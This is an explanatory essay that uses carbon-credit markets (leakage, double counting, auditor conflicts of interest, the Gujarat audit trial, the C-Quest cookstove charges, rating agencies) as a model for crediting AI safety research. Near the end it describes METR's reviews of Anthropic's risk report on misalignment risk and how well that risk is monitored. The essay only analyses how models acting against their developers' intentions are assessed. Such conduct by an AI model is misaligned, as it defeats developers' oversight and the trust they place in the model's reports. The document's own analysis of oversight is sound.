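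The four years end in mid-2027. Other promises have already changed. Gallagher reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its safety framework appeared to require, and then called the framework's wording ambiguous. That same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that commitment, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

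A forest owner who cuts down credited trees has to replace the credits, but OpenAI owed nobody anything when it dissolved the team. A crediting programme could avoid most of this problem by following California, which issues forest credits only after an auditor has checked a year of growth. If the programme issues credits only for finished research, a lab that abandons its plans gets no credits for them. But somebody has to pay the researchers until the work is finished, which is hardest for the small labs that need the money most.

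### When the logging moves elsewhere

Suppose a forest owner stops cutting 100 truckloads of timber a year. Builders still want wood, so the price rises a little. Other owners respond by cutting more, and some builders respond by using less. If other owners cut 80 more truckloads and builders do without 20, the leakage is 80%. In general,

leakage = extra cutting elsewhere / (extra cutting elsewhere + wood that buyers do without)

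This kind of leakage is hard to see because the owner hasn't moved any logging. The extra trees are cut in forests unconnected to the project, perhaps in another country.

Programmes deal with displacement by deducting a fixed share. California's most common projects improve forest management, and for these it assumes that 20% of the reduced harvest moves elsewhere. It deducts 3.6% a year for forests that would have become farms or houses, and up to 50% for replanted land, depending on how likely the new trees are to push farming into other forests. The California Air Resources Board calls its method for managed forests scientifically sound and accurate.

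Other programmes and researchers use much higher figures. Washington State deducts 40%. Harriet Morgan, commenting for the state's wildlife department, argued that published studies put leakage in the United States at 80% or more. She suggested deducting 60%, because 80% might discourage most owners from joining.

One of these studies looked at the Pacific Northwest in the 1990s, when the government cut logging on public land by 85%. Softwood prices rose by about 15%, and David Wear and Brian Murray estimated that 84% of the lost harvest moved, with 43% going elsewhere in the region, 15% to other parts of the country and 26% to Canada. If the same applied to California's projects, an owner who kept 100 tonnes in the trees would receive 80 credits for a benefit of 16 tonnes.

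Murray (2019) wrote to California's legislators that a policy brief by Barbara Haya, a researcher at Berkeley, had misinterpreted the study in arguing that the state underestimates leakage. The 84% is leakage of timber, but credits need to account for leakage of carbon, which can be very different. If logging moves from an old, dense forest to a young plantation, the same amount of timber may be cut with a much smaller loss of carbon. Estimates of carbon leakage for American forests that owners set aside range from 16% to 68%, not counting logging that moves abroad.

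A newer study by Adam Daigneault and colleagues used a model of the world's timber markets to estimate leakage of both timber and carbon. According to The Nature Conservancy's *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought*, it found that timber leakage is a poor guide to carbon leakage, which varies widely and is often lower than researchers had thought. Permanently protecting a forest often caused less leakage than delaying its harvest, because it raised timber prices more and so encouraged other owners to look after their forests. Leakage also grew as more of the surrounding land joined similar projects. The Nature Conservancy led the research and is working on a leakage tool for Verra, so it has an interest in the subject. Its argument that programmes should measure carbon leakage is still convincing, and the right deduction probably differs a lot from one forest to the next.

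The timing of the leakage deduction also matters. California credits much of the avoided logging in a project's first year but spreads the deduction over 100 years. Haya estimated that deducting all the leakage immediately would reduce the credits by 35% even at the current 20% leakage rate, and by 51–82% at rates between 40% and 80%.

### Moving researchers around

An AI safety lab could sell credits for expanding one team while cutting another, much as a landowner might sell credits for protecting one forest while moving the logging to another valley. Suppose a lab has 30 people studying what happens inside models and 20 testing how models respond to attacks. It enrols the first team in a credit programme, expands it to 50 people and sells 20 credits, one for each added researcher. It also cuts the second team to 5. The lab now has 55 safety researchers instead of 50, so only 5 of the 20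 credits represent additional work.

To prevent a lab from earning credits for one safety team while shrinking another, a programme could count all of the lab's safety work. Two big voluntary carbon registries do something similar. If a project's timber harvest falls by more than 5%, the owner has to show that it isn't logging more on its other land. But owners can pass by writing a plan for more logging there at least two years before the project starts. A lab could likewise announce early that it planned to shrink the other team anyway.

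Hiring is harder to deal with, because the loss happens in someone else's organisation. Suppose the outside lab uses the credit money to hire 40 researchers for the developer that owes 100 units. If 24 of them come from university safety groups and nobody replaces them, the field gains only 16 people. The developer's duty has then produced only 60 + 16 = 76 units, even though all 40 researchers work at the lab and would not be there without the credits. The additionality test doesn't catch this, because it covers only the seller.

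The displacement works a lot like leakage in the timber market:

displaced share = hires from other safety groups / all hires

Credits would displace a lot of research in the first year, when the number of trained people is limited. Higher pay would then attract students and engineers to the field, and universities could refill their posts, so the displaced share should fall. A university also loses the students a departing professor would have taught, and that loss may not appear for years.

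Some displacement is good. If 10 of the 40 had been making models more capable at an AI company, their move gives the field 10 more safety researchers and may slow capabilities research a little. A programme would therefore need to know where each new researcher came from and what happened to the old job. It could ask the seller where the researcher came from, but the seller wouldn't know what happened to the old job. A flat deduction would be simpler, but nobody has the evidence to say whether it should be 20% or 80% for research, and economists took decades to narrow the range for timber even to what it is now.

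### Two credits for one tonne

A registry gives every credit its own serial number, so an owner can't easily sell the same credit twice. But two projects can earn separate credits for the same tonne.

Suppose a company hands out efficient stoves in villages next to a protected forest. Families collect less firewood, which keeps 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the trees, and the company earns 1,500 credits. The owner of the forest project then measures its trees, finds 1,500 tonnes more than the baseline predicted, and earns 1,500 credits too. Together, the projects have earned 3,000 credits for keeping 1,500 tonnes out of the atmosphere. They may use different programmes and auditors, and each auditor's sums could be right. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative's *Improved Forest Management* (2024), which scores types of carbon project, includes such indirect overlaps among its quality criteria.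 To prevent this double counting, the programmes would have to compare maps of where their projects operate and divide the credits between overlapping projects.

Countries can also double count by selling credits abroad and still counting the reductions towards their own targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement. The agreement's remedy is a "corresponding adjustment", in which the selling country raises its reported emissions by the number of tonnes it sold and the buying country lowers its own by the same amount.

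Here is an invented example with figures in millions of tonnes. The seller's projects have cut its emissions from 100 to 90, and it sells the 10 to a buyer that emits 110:

| | Actual emissions | Reported without adjustment | Reported with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling country | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Buying country | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 190 | 200 |

The adjustment prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions from going uncounted. It also requires the selling country to find another way to meet its target, which gives it a reason to ask whether the credits are worth selling.

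That reason disappears if the target is too easy. If the selling country had promised only to stay below 120 million tonnes, it could report 100 and still comply. Joint Implementation had this weakness, because Russia and Ukraine could cancel spare allowances to cover bad credits. Countries also don't have to make the adjustment for every credit. Many credits that companies buy voluntarily come without one, on the reasoning that a company's claim isn't part of any country's accounts.

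### One paper in three annual reports

The outside lab lists its 40 units of research in its annual report. The developer counts the same 40 towards its duty and reports 100 units in total. A charity that gave the lab a grant tells its donors that it funded 40. The three reports add up to 180 units, but the researchers did only 100.

The charity and the lab can both describe the work, but double counting becomes a problem when more than one of them uses it to meet an obligation, or when a government adds up the reports to decide whether the field is doing enough. A registry could give each paper an identifier and record who had claimed it, and each report could separate research the organisation did from research it paid for. The registry would also need a rule for joint papers, since three labs with one author each might all ask for a full credit.

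If the seller also owes research, the programme needs something like a corresponding adjustment. Suppose companies A and B each owe 100 units. A does 120 and sells 20 to B, which does 80. A then has to report 100, so that the two reports add up to the 200 units the companies did. If A reports 120, the total is 220 because 20 units are counted twice. But the adjustment would not help if A had planned to do 120 units anyway. B would do 20 fewer because of the sale and A would do no more, so the total would fall by 20 units even though the accounts were consistent.

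Projects are more likely to overlap if credits reward results. Suppose one group discovers a way to trick a model into giving dangerous advice, a second writes a test for it, and a third trains the model to resist it. If a credit stands for a hazard removed, all three can reasonably claim credit for removing this one. Crediting hours of work would avoid the dispute, because each group would claim only its own hours, but the programme would no longer measure whether anyone removed the hazard.

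## Auditing the seller's claims

A registry can stop two companies from counting the same paper, but someone still has to check that the lab did the work it describes. In carbon markets, private firms called validation and verification bodies do the equivalent checks.

### What a carbon auditor checks

Before registration, the auditor judges whether the project document follows the chosen methodology. For example, the baseline must use the approved formula with inputs from a permitted source, and the argument for additionality must cover every step. Before the programme issues credits, the auditor checks the owner's monitoring report, which may rely on fuel records, tree measurements or household surveys.

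As with the CDM's additionality test, most of the evidence comes from the seller. *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024), filed by the US commodities regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), in a lawsuit over cookstove credits, describes the process. The programme bases its decisions largely on reports from the project owner, who typically signs a statement that they are accurate. The registry then publishes key facts for buyers. Some come directly from the owner and others come from the owner through the auditor, so when the two agree, a buyer may be looking at the same figures twice.

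Even a perfect audit only confirms that a project followed the rules. In the boiler example, if the approved formula puts the old boiler's emissions at 1,000 tonnes, an auditor who suspects they would have been only 800 has no grounds to object. Most of the over-crediting for cookstoves and forests didn't require breaking the rules, because the methodologies permitted the generous inputs. An auditor warned about one of Verra's forest methodologies in 2008, but Verra kept the disputed version as an option, and later auditors had to accept it.

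### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

The project owner usually chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) list carbon offsets among the many fields with this arrangement, along with financial accounting and food safety.

Suppose an owner will drop any auditor who reports a problem. Let *v* be the profit the auditor expects from this client's future business, *q* the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *L* what the auditor loses if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money will go easy on the client when

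*v* > *qL*

If the auditor makes $5,000 on each audit and expects ten more from this client, the future business, *v*, is worth $50,000. If losing its accreditation would cost the auditor $1 million, a false report is profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is above 5%.

Most auditors may be more honest than this, but that doesn't help much when owners can shop around. If nine auditors out of ten are strict, owners will hear about the tenth and give that one more and more of the work. An auditor who skips the measurements can also charge less than one who takes them.

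### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on auditors' pay comes from a randomised trial that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The trial covered industrial pollution, such as wastewater and boiler smoke, and involved no carbon credits.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At least some auditors were evidently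 not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to have audits. The researchers put about half of them into a new system at random and left the rest in the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
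| Who re-checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured again at a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The auditors knew a re-check was possible but not where it would happen. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average payment stayed at 45,000.

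Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many gave a plausible figure just under it. Such false reports were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common under the new system.

Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

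About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay wouldn't help much without re-checks, because a plant could still bribe the auditor. Re-checks alone would be weak if plants could still hire auditors known to be lenient. In the formula above, random assignment makes *v* independent of what the auditor reports, and re-checks raise *q*.

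A carbon programme could copy all of this by charging a fee for each credit and using the money to pay auditors it assigns itself. This would probably reduce false reports about things that someone can measure again, such as how much fuel a factory burned. It wouldn't help with the baseline, which a second auditor can't measure either. The drop in pollution may not carry over, because Gujarat's plants cleaned up when the regulator punished bad readings, whereas a carbon project with honest readings just earns fewer credits.

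### The C-Quest cookstove charges

The CFTC's lawsuit is against Kenneth Newcombe, who founded the cookstove company C-Quest Capital and ran it until February 2024. C-Quest had managed the installation of millions of stoves in Africa, Asia and Central America, which made it one of the largest companies of its kind. The CFTC alleges that the fraud ran from at least 2019 to late 2023 and worked roughly like this:

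1. C-Quest surveyed a small number of households to find out how many stoves were still in use, then applied the result to the whole project.
2. When staff found missing or broken stoves, they sometimes rebuilt them and reported that the stoves had been there all along, or left the household out of the survey.
3. The company arranged for a local agent to falsify survey results on how much families used the stoves and how efficient they were.
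4. In about September 2022, the surveys for one project gave a low figure for emissions avoided. Newcombe gave an employee a higher target for credits per household. The employee said that someone would have to alter the data to reach it, and staff then did so.
5. C-Quest sent the altered figures to the registry, which issued the credits. In November 2023, Newcombe signed a statement that the information was accurate.

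According to the CFTC, staff called changing the data "managing" it, and the company received millions more credits than it should have. Newcombe sat on the registry's board for at least part of this time. The CFTC describes the auditors as recipients of the false reports and doesn't accuse them of taking part.

The CFTC (2024) sued Newcombe in October 2024 and settled its charges against the company and its former chief operating officer on the same day. Federal prosecutors also charged Newcombe with wire fraud and commodities fraud, accusing him of faking data to obtain credits and secure more than $100 million in investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carbon Offset Pioneer Charged With $100 Million Fraud Scheme* (2024). He could face up to 20 years in prison.

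That December, a judge delayed the trial of Newcombe and another former executive, Tridip Goswami, because Newcombe needed cancer treatment, as Carbon Pulse reported in *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). In August 2025, the judge declined to speed up the case, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025). The allegations against both men remain unproven.

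The over-crediting is less in doubt. Keating reports in *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital* that Verra cancelled five million of C-Quest's credits after an internal investigation.

Re-checks like Gujarat's could catch this kind of fraud cheaply. Suppose a project's owner reports that 90% of its stoves are still in use, but only 60% are. If an inspector visits 20 households at random, the chance of finding 18 or more stoves in use is less than 1 in 250. The visits would have to be unannounced, because an owner who knew the addresses in advance could rebuild the missing stoves first.

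### The German fuel quota

Germany requires companies that sell petrol and diesel to cut their fuel's emissions by a set percentage. For several years, they could meet a limited part of this quota with certificates from projects that reduced emissions at oil fields abroad, for example by capturing gas that operators would otherwise have burned off. Many of these projects were in China. The German Environment Agency approved the projects and issued the certificates, but relied on reports from private auditors.

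In 2024, suspicions grew that some of the Chinese projects did not exist as described or had been running before they applied. Berlin prosecutors opened a fraud investigation into 17 people who managed or worked for auditing firms, and police searched several offices that July. The government closed the scheme to new projects. The investigation does not prove that the 17 did anything wrong, and some of them may have received false documents.

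In the C-Quest case, prosecutors accuse a seller of deceiving its auditors, while in the Berlin case the auditors themselves are suspects. A random second inspection by someone else might have helped the agency there, but more paperwork from auditors would not have.

Fuel suppliers used these certificates in place of cuts that the law required, so a supplier that relied on certificates from a nonexistent project missed its quota even though its accounts showed full compliance. The hypothetical AI developer would be in the same position if its outside lab had made up some of the 40 units.

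### Complaints about conflicts of interest in 2026

The dispute over who pays auditors has continued. In the opinion article *The carbon offset industry on trial* (2026), SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, argues that when a community rejects a carbon project, everyone along the supply chain still wants it to go ahead. Developers earn money when a programme approves their projects, and they typically pay the auditors and certifiers.

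SOMO is a critic of offsets, and its argument is about motives. But the argument applies to a part of the audit that is especially easy to get wrong. An auditor can check a fuel bill against a bank statement, but a finding that a village freely agreed to a project depends on whom the auditor asks and who else is in the room.

A different conflict of interest came up in December. The consulting and accounting firm Deloitte is buying EU-certified carbon removals, which are credits for taking carbon dioxide out of the air, while advising the European Commission on how businesses can use such credits. Euronews' *Deloitte's dual role raises conflict-of-interest concerns in EU carbon market* (2026) reports that this has raised concerns about corporate influence on the new market.

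Deloitte is a buyer and an adviser here, not the auditor of the credits. A buyer gains if the rules let companies make bigger claims with the credits they hold. That doesn't show its advice was bad, and the Commission would struggle to find advisers who know the market but have no stake in it. Newcombe's seat on the registry's board raised a similar problem, because it gave a seller a say in running the body that issued its credits.

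An AI safety credit programme would probably have trouble finding independent auditors early on. The people who know most about safety research work for the companies that would buy the credits, the labs that would sell them, or groups that depend on either for money or access.

### Outside audits of AI companies

The six companies that signed the White House accord on AI now have deadlines for some of their promises. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

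The companies will thus hire their own auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system, and will do so a month before the standards for those controls are due. This won't necessarily lead to false reports, particularly while the public is paying close attention. But a company has more room than usual to pick a friendly auditor if it can choose one before anyone has settled what counts as a pass.

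*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more developed system. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would check whether AI developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance.

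Ball's main argument for several bodies is that nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI, so different approaches should compete. He also wants them to oversee whole companies, since developers update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. Overseeing whole companies would also suit a safety research duty, which applies to the company.

Developers may pick the most lenient certifier. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, with the government supervising the certifiers. In Gujarat, government certification and the threat of losing it weren't enough to prevent lenient audits while plants could still choose their auditors. Assigning certifiers at random would fix this but remove much of the competition Ball wants. A compromise might be to let certifiers compete on their methods and have the government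 re-check a random sample of their work, with the results affecting their pay.

### What METR could and couldn't establish

The best example of an outside review of an AI company comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. In one section, the company argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was unlikely.

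A reviewer of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had to assess the claims in its headings, including that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unnoticed is "very unlikely" and that harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A carbon auditor can at least recalculate the number of credits, but there is no formula for checking "very unlikely". The report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the company's own model.

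Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A carbon auditor with a similar view would report that the forest was still standing, but that the project might have had little to do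 with it.

Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion. They also read examples that the public version left out, which made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have come away with too favourable a view. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's own account, so they could not tell what Anthropic had left out of both versions.

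METR had more access for two documents that it published in November, this time on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had begun giving METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's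 July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A threshold makes this sort of error tempting. A company with a figure of 1.97 can truthfully say "below two", much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. In this case, however, Anthropic gave METR the uncomfortable figures and let it describe the disagreement.

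According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's own estimate was also about two, but METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

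Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere might be dangerous, but a company with something embarrassing to hide would say the same. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

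METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic still decides whether METR can review its work again, so an evaluator that wants to continue has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. So far METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for planned changes.

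### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks "auditing" is the wrong word for this work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside groups to investigate important questions as scientists would, and to publish as much of their evidence as possible.

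One of Cotra's reasons is that other scientists can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one only if evaluators publish their evidence and methods along with their verdict. Publishing them therefore makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. Cotra accepts that disclosure will never be complete. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

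Public project documents and satellite images of the forests allowed independent researchers to show that many carbon credits were unsound, even though auditors had approved the projects.

The outside lab in the hypothetical example could publish more easily than Anthropic, because the lab sells research that it would normally publish. A programme could therefore refuse to issue credits for work without public results and code. It would need exceptions, for example for a paper that explains how to break into a widely used model. The developer's 60 in-house units would be harder to check than the 40 it buys, because in-house research is more likely to involve trade secrets.

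### Auditing a lab that sells credits

A programme could use most of the Gujarat design for the outside lab. It would charge a fee on each credit, assign a reviewer at random and send a second reviewer to re-check a fifth of the units. Suppose 10 of the lab's 40 units were really work on making models more capable. If the second reviewer picked 8 units at random, there would be a 92% chance of picking at least one of those 10.

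Auditors of research credits would have to judge whether a paper counts as safety research, and two competent reviewers can easily disagree about that. In Gujarat's pollution audits, two people who measured the same wastewater with the same equipment should have got similar results, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence against the auditor. If a credit programme cut an auditor's pay for every disagreement, auditors would learn to guess what their colleagues would say.

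AI safety may also have too few reviewers. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more auditing capacity than the new system needed. But few people can judge research on, say, whether a model is hiding its goals, and many of them work or have worked for the labs involved.

Auditing takes proportionally more work when the sellers are small. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time in total. If a unit is a year of one researcher's work, audits on that scale would add only about 1% to the work if one lab sold all 40 units, but about 50% if 40 small groups sold one each. The programme would have to use lighter checks on small sellers or combine several of them in one audit.

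None of these checks would show whether the lab would have done the 40 units anyway. A second reviewer could read the lab's budget and grant applications, but the first reviewer already saw them.

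## Rating credits and reforming the market

An auditor checks whether a project followed its programme's rules, but much of the over-crediting in carbon markets happened within the rules. Since 2020, several private companies have sold ratings of how likely a credit is to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide actually avoided or removed. Crediting programmes have also rewritten many of their rules.

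### How an agency scores a credit

Sylvera, BeZero and Calyx Global are among the best-known rating agencies. *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies* (Wawrzynowicz, Krey and Samaniego, 2023) compares them with a smaller agency, Renoster, using published methods, interviews and some internal material. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against weak credits, paid for the study.

All four agencies look at additionality, the baseline, leakage and permanence, then combine their findings into a grade. How they combine them makes a big difference. Suppose an agency gave marks out of 10, and a wind farm that would have been profitable anyway scored 0 for additionality and 10 for everything else. Its average would be 7.5, although none of its credits are sound. In the formula for the offset achievement ratio, by contrast, additionality multiplies everything else, so a zero there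 makes the whole result zero. An agency can get close to this by letting a poor additionality score cap the overall grade:

| Agency | Scale | Overall grade if additionality gets the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| BeZero | AAA to D | BB at best, usually B or C |
| Sylvera | AAA to D | D, or C in at most a tenth of cases |
| Calyx Global | A+ to E | E |
| Renoster | A number, where 1 means that the credits match the real reduction | 0 |

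BB is the fifth of BeZero's eight grades, so a project with no additionality could in theory be rated near the middle of the scale. Wawrzynowicz and colleagues recommend a strict cap.

The letter ratings describe a likelihood, and a buyer can't convert a B into tonnes. The hypothetical AI developer would need a number, because its shortfall depends on *a*, the share of its credits that are additional. Renoster gives a number, but its score excludes leakage. By June 2023, Renoster had fully rated only ten projects, compared with more than 370 for Calyx.

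The agencies sell subscriptions, mainly to credit traders, online marketplaces and corporate sustainability departments. Unlike an auditor, an agency doesn't need the project owner to hire it again, and Wawrzynowicz and colleagues found no evident conflicts of interest. But a trader who already holds a credit gains if its rating goes up. Subscriptions also encourage secrecy, because an agency that depends on them can't publish all of its work for free. In 2023, Sylvera and Calyx published only some of their ratings and none of the reasoning behind them. BeZero published all of its ratings, each with a short explanation.

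### The same forest with different grades

Wawrzynowicz and colleagues found six forest projects that at least three of the agencies had rated. The agencies disagreed most about these three:

| Project | BeZero (AAA to D) | Sylvera (Tier 1 to Tier 3) | Calyx Global (A to E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecomapua, Brazil | C | Tier 1 | D |
| Keo Seima, Cambodia | A | Tier 1, under review | E |
| Mai Ndombe, Democratic Republic of Congo | B | Tier 2, under review | E |

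Calyx gave its lowest grade to five of the six projects. Adjusting for Calyx's stricter grading would not have been enough, because Calyx and BeZero also ranked projects differently. Of these three, BeZero ranked Keo Seima first and Ecomapua last, while Calyx ranked Ecomapua first. A buyer looking for the best of the three would therefore have chosen differently depending on which agency it subscribed to. The agencies agreed more about the other projects, and all of them gave low grades to Luangwa in Zambia and Guanaré in Uruguay.

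Calyx Global (2026) attributes such differences partly to how agencies group the risks. For example, it scores additionality and over-crediting separately, while Sylvera included the baseline in its additionality score.

Six forests are too few to establish how often the agencies agree. Some disagreement is also inevitable, since even the two teams of scientists who studied the same 26 forest projects often disagreed. Perfect agreement wouldn't show that the ratings were right. Testing that would require comparing many ratings with later measurements of what the projects achieved.

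### The Core Carbon Principles

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), a non-profit, sets a minimum standard called the Core Carbon Principles. It assesses crediting programmes and their methodologies but doesn't rate individual projects. It first approves a programme after checking criteria including governance, credit tracking and independent auditing. Then staff or a working group evaluate each of the programme's methodologies, a committee makes a recommendation and the board decides. A credit can carry the council's label only if both the programme and the methodology have passed.

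By May 2026, the council had approved about ten programmes, including Verra and the Gold Standard. It had approved 40 methodologies and found that 25 fell short, according to ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*. Verra (2026) announced two more approvals in August, for rice growing and landfill gas.

For cookstoves, we can compare the council's decisions, listed in ICVCM's *Assessment Status*, with the over-crediting that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimated:

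| Cookstove methodology | Council's decision | Times too many credits |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Standard metered | Approved | 1.5 |
| Gold Standard main method | Approved | 8.9 |
| Gold Standard simplified | Refused | 19.8 |
| CDM method for efficient stoves | Refused | 23.5 |

The council refused the two worst methodologies and approved the best one. Its approval of the main methodology is harder to defend on these figures. However, the 8.9 estimate has a very wide margin of error, and approving a methodology doesn't mean that every credit issued under it gets the label.

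The council's working group judged the CDM's methodology for destroying HFC-23 very unlikely to pass and put it at the back of the queue. HFC-23 projects did better than any other type that Probst and colleagues covered, but some refrigerant plants gamed the methodology's early versions, so the council has good reason to be cautious.

According to Calyx Global, Verra kept its older avoided-deforestation methodologies out of the assessment. In May 2026, the council rejected the ART programme's rules for heavily forested regions that have lost little forest. Those rules had already produced 58.4 million credits. To get approval, ART will have to require sellers to provide evidence that future forest loss would be much higher than past loss. That is the right requirement, but owners of REDD+ projects had made the same claim about their own forests.

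Some approvals exclude nearly all the credits that projects have already earned:

| Approved methodology | Credits issued so far | Credits that can carry the label |
|---|---|---|
| Verra, methane from coal mines (versions 6–8) | 6.44 million | Few |
| ACR, improved forest management in the US (version 2.0) | 13.3 million | 2.7 million at first |
| Gold Standard, methane from rice fields | About 50,000 | None |

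So approval is not automatic, but the label covers very little of the market. About 107 million credits had qualified by April 2026, less than 6% of the 1.9 billion that Probst and colleagues attributed to independent programmes, and those programmes have issued more since. About 63 million of the labelled credits were still for sale. Voluntary buyers retired about 190 million credits in 2024, and at that rate those 63 million would last about four months.

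### New rules for wind farms and forests

Verra and the Gold Standard had already stopped accepting wind projects in most countries when the council rejected several older renewable energy methodologies in July 2024. Verra then wrote a stricter methodology for wind, solar and other renewable power, which the council approved with conditions in May 2026. Verra (2026) says this makes it possible to credit renewable projects in more countries.

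Under the council's conditions, an applicant has to show that credit money "increases decisively" the project's return and lifts it to the level that investors require. The CDM didn't require the return to reach that level, so the hypothetical wind farm, which earned 6.8% a year without credits and 7.8% with them, could pass if its owner claimed that investors wanted 9%. That claim would now disqualify the project. But the owner could still claim that investors wanted 7.5%, and an auditor would have to decide whether one extra percentage point counts as decisive.

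Under Verra's new REDD+ methodology, project owners no longer choose the reference area. Verra starts from the expected forest loss in a whole region and uses a risk map to divide it among the forests there. Verra's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that Verra has published final maps for Colombia, Cambodia and Mai Ndombe, and has picked the data companies that will produce more.

Suppose a region is expected to lose 5,000 hectares of forest a year. Under the old rules, ten projects could each choose a pessimistic reference area and together claim to be preventing a loss of 12,000 hectares. Under the new rules, their baselines can't add up to more than 5,000, however many projects join.

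Owners can still decide whether to join after seeing the map. Suppose the map gives two forests a baseline of 200 hectares each, but without the projects one would lose 300 and the other only 100. If both projects stop all the loss, they save 400 hectares and earn credits for 400, so the errors cancel out. But the owner of the riskier forest gets credit for only two-thirds of what the project saves and may decide joining isn't worth the trouble. If only the other owner joins, half the credits represent no real savings. How much this matters depends on how well owners know their own forests and how often the maps are wrong.

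### Rules for buyers

Two organisations try to influence how companies use credits. The Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative (VCMI) sets guidelines for companies' claims about credits, and the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) sets standards for companies' emissions targets. Both stress that credits should not replace a company's own emissions cuts, according to 10 New Insights in Climate Science.

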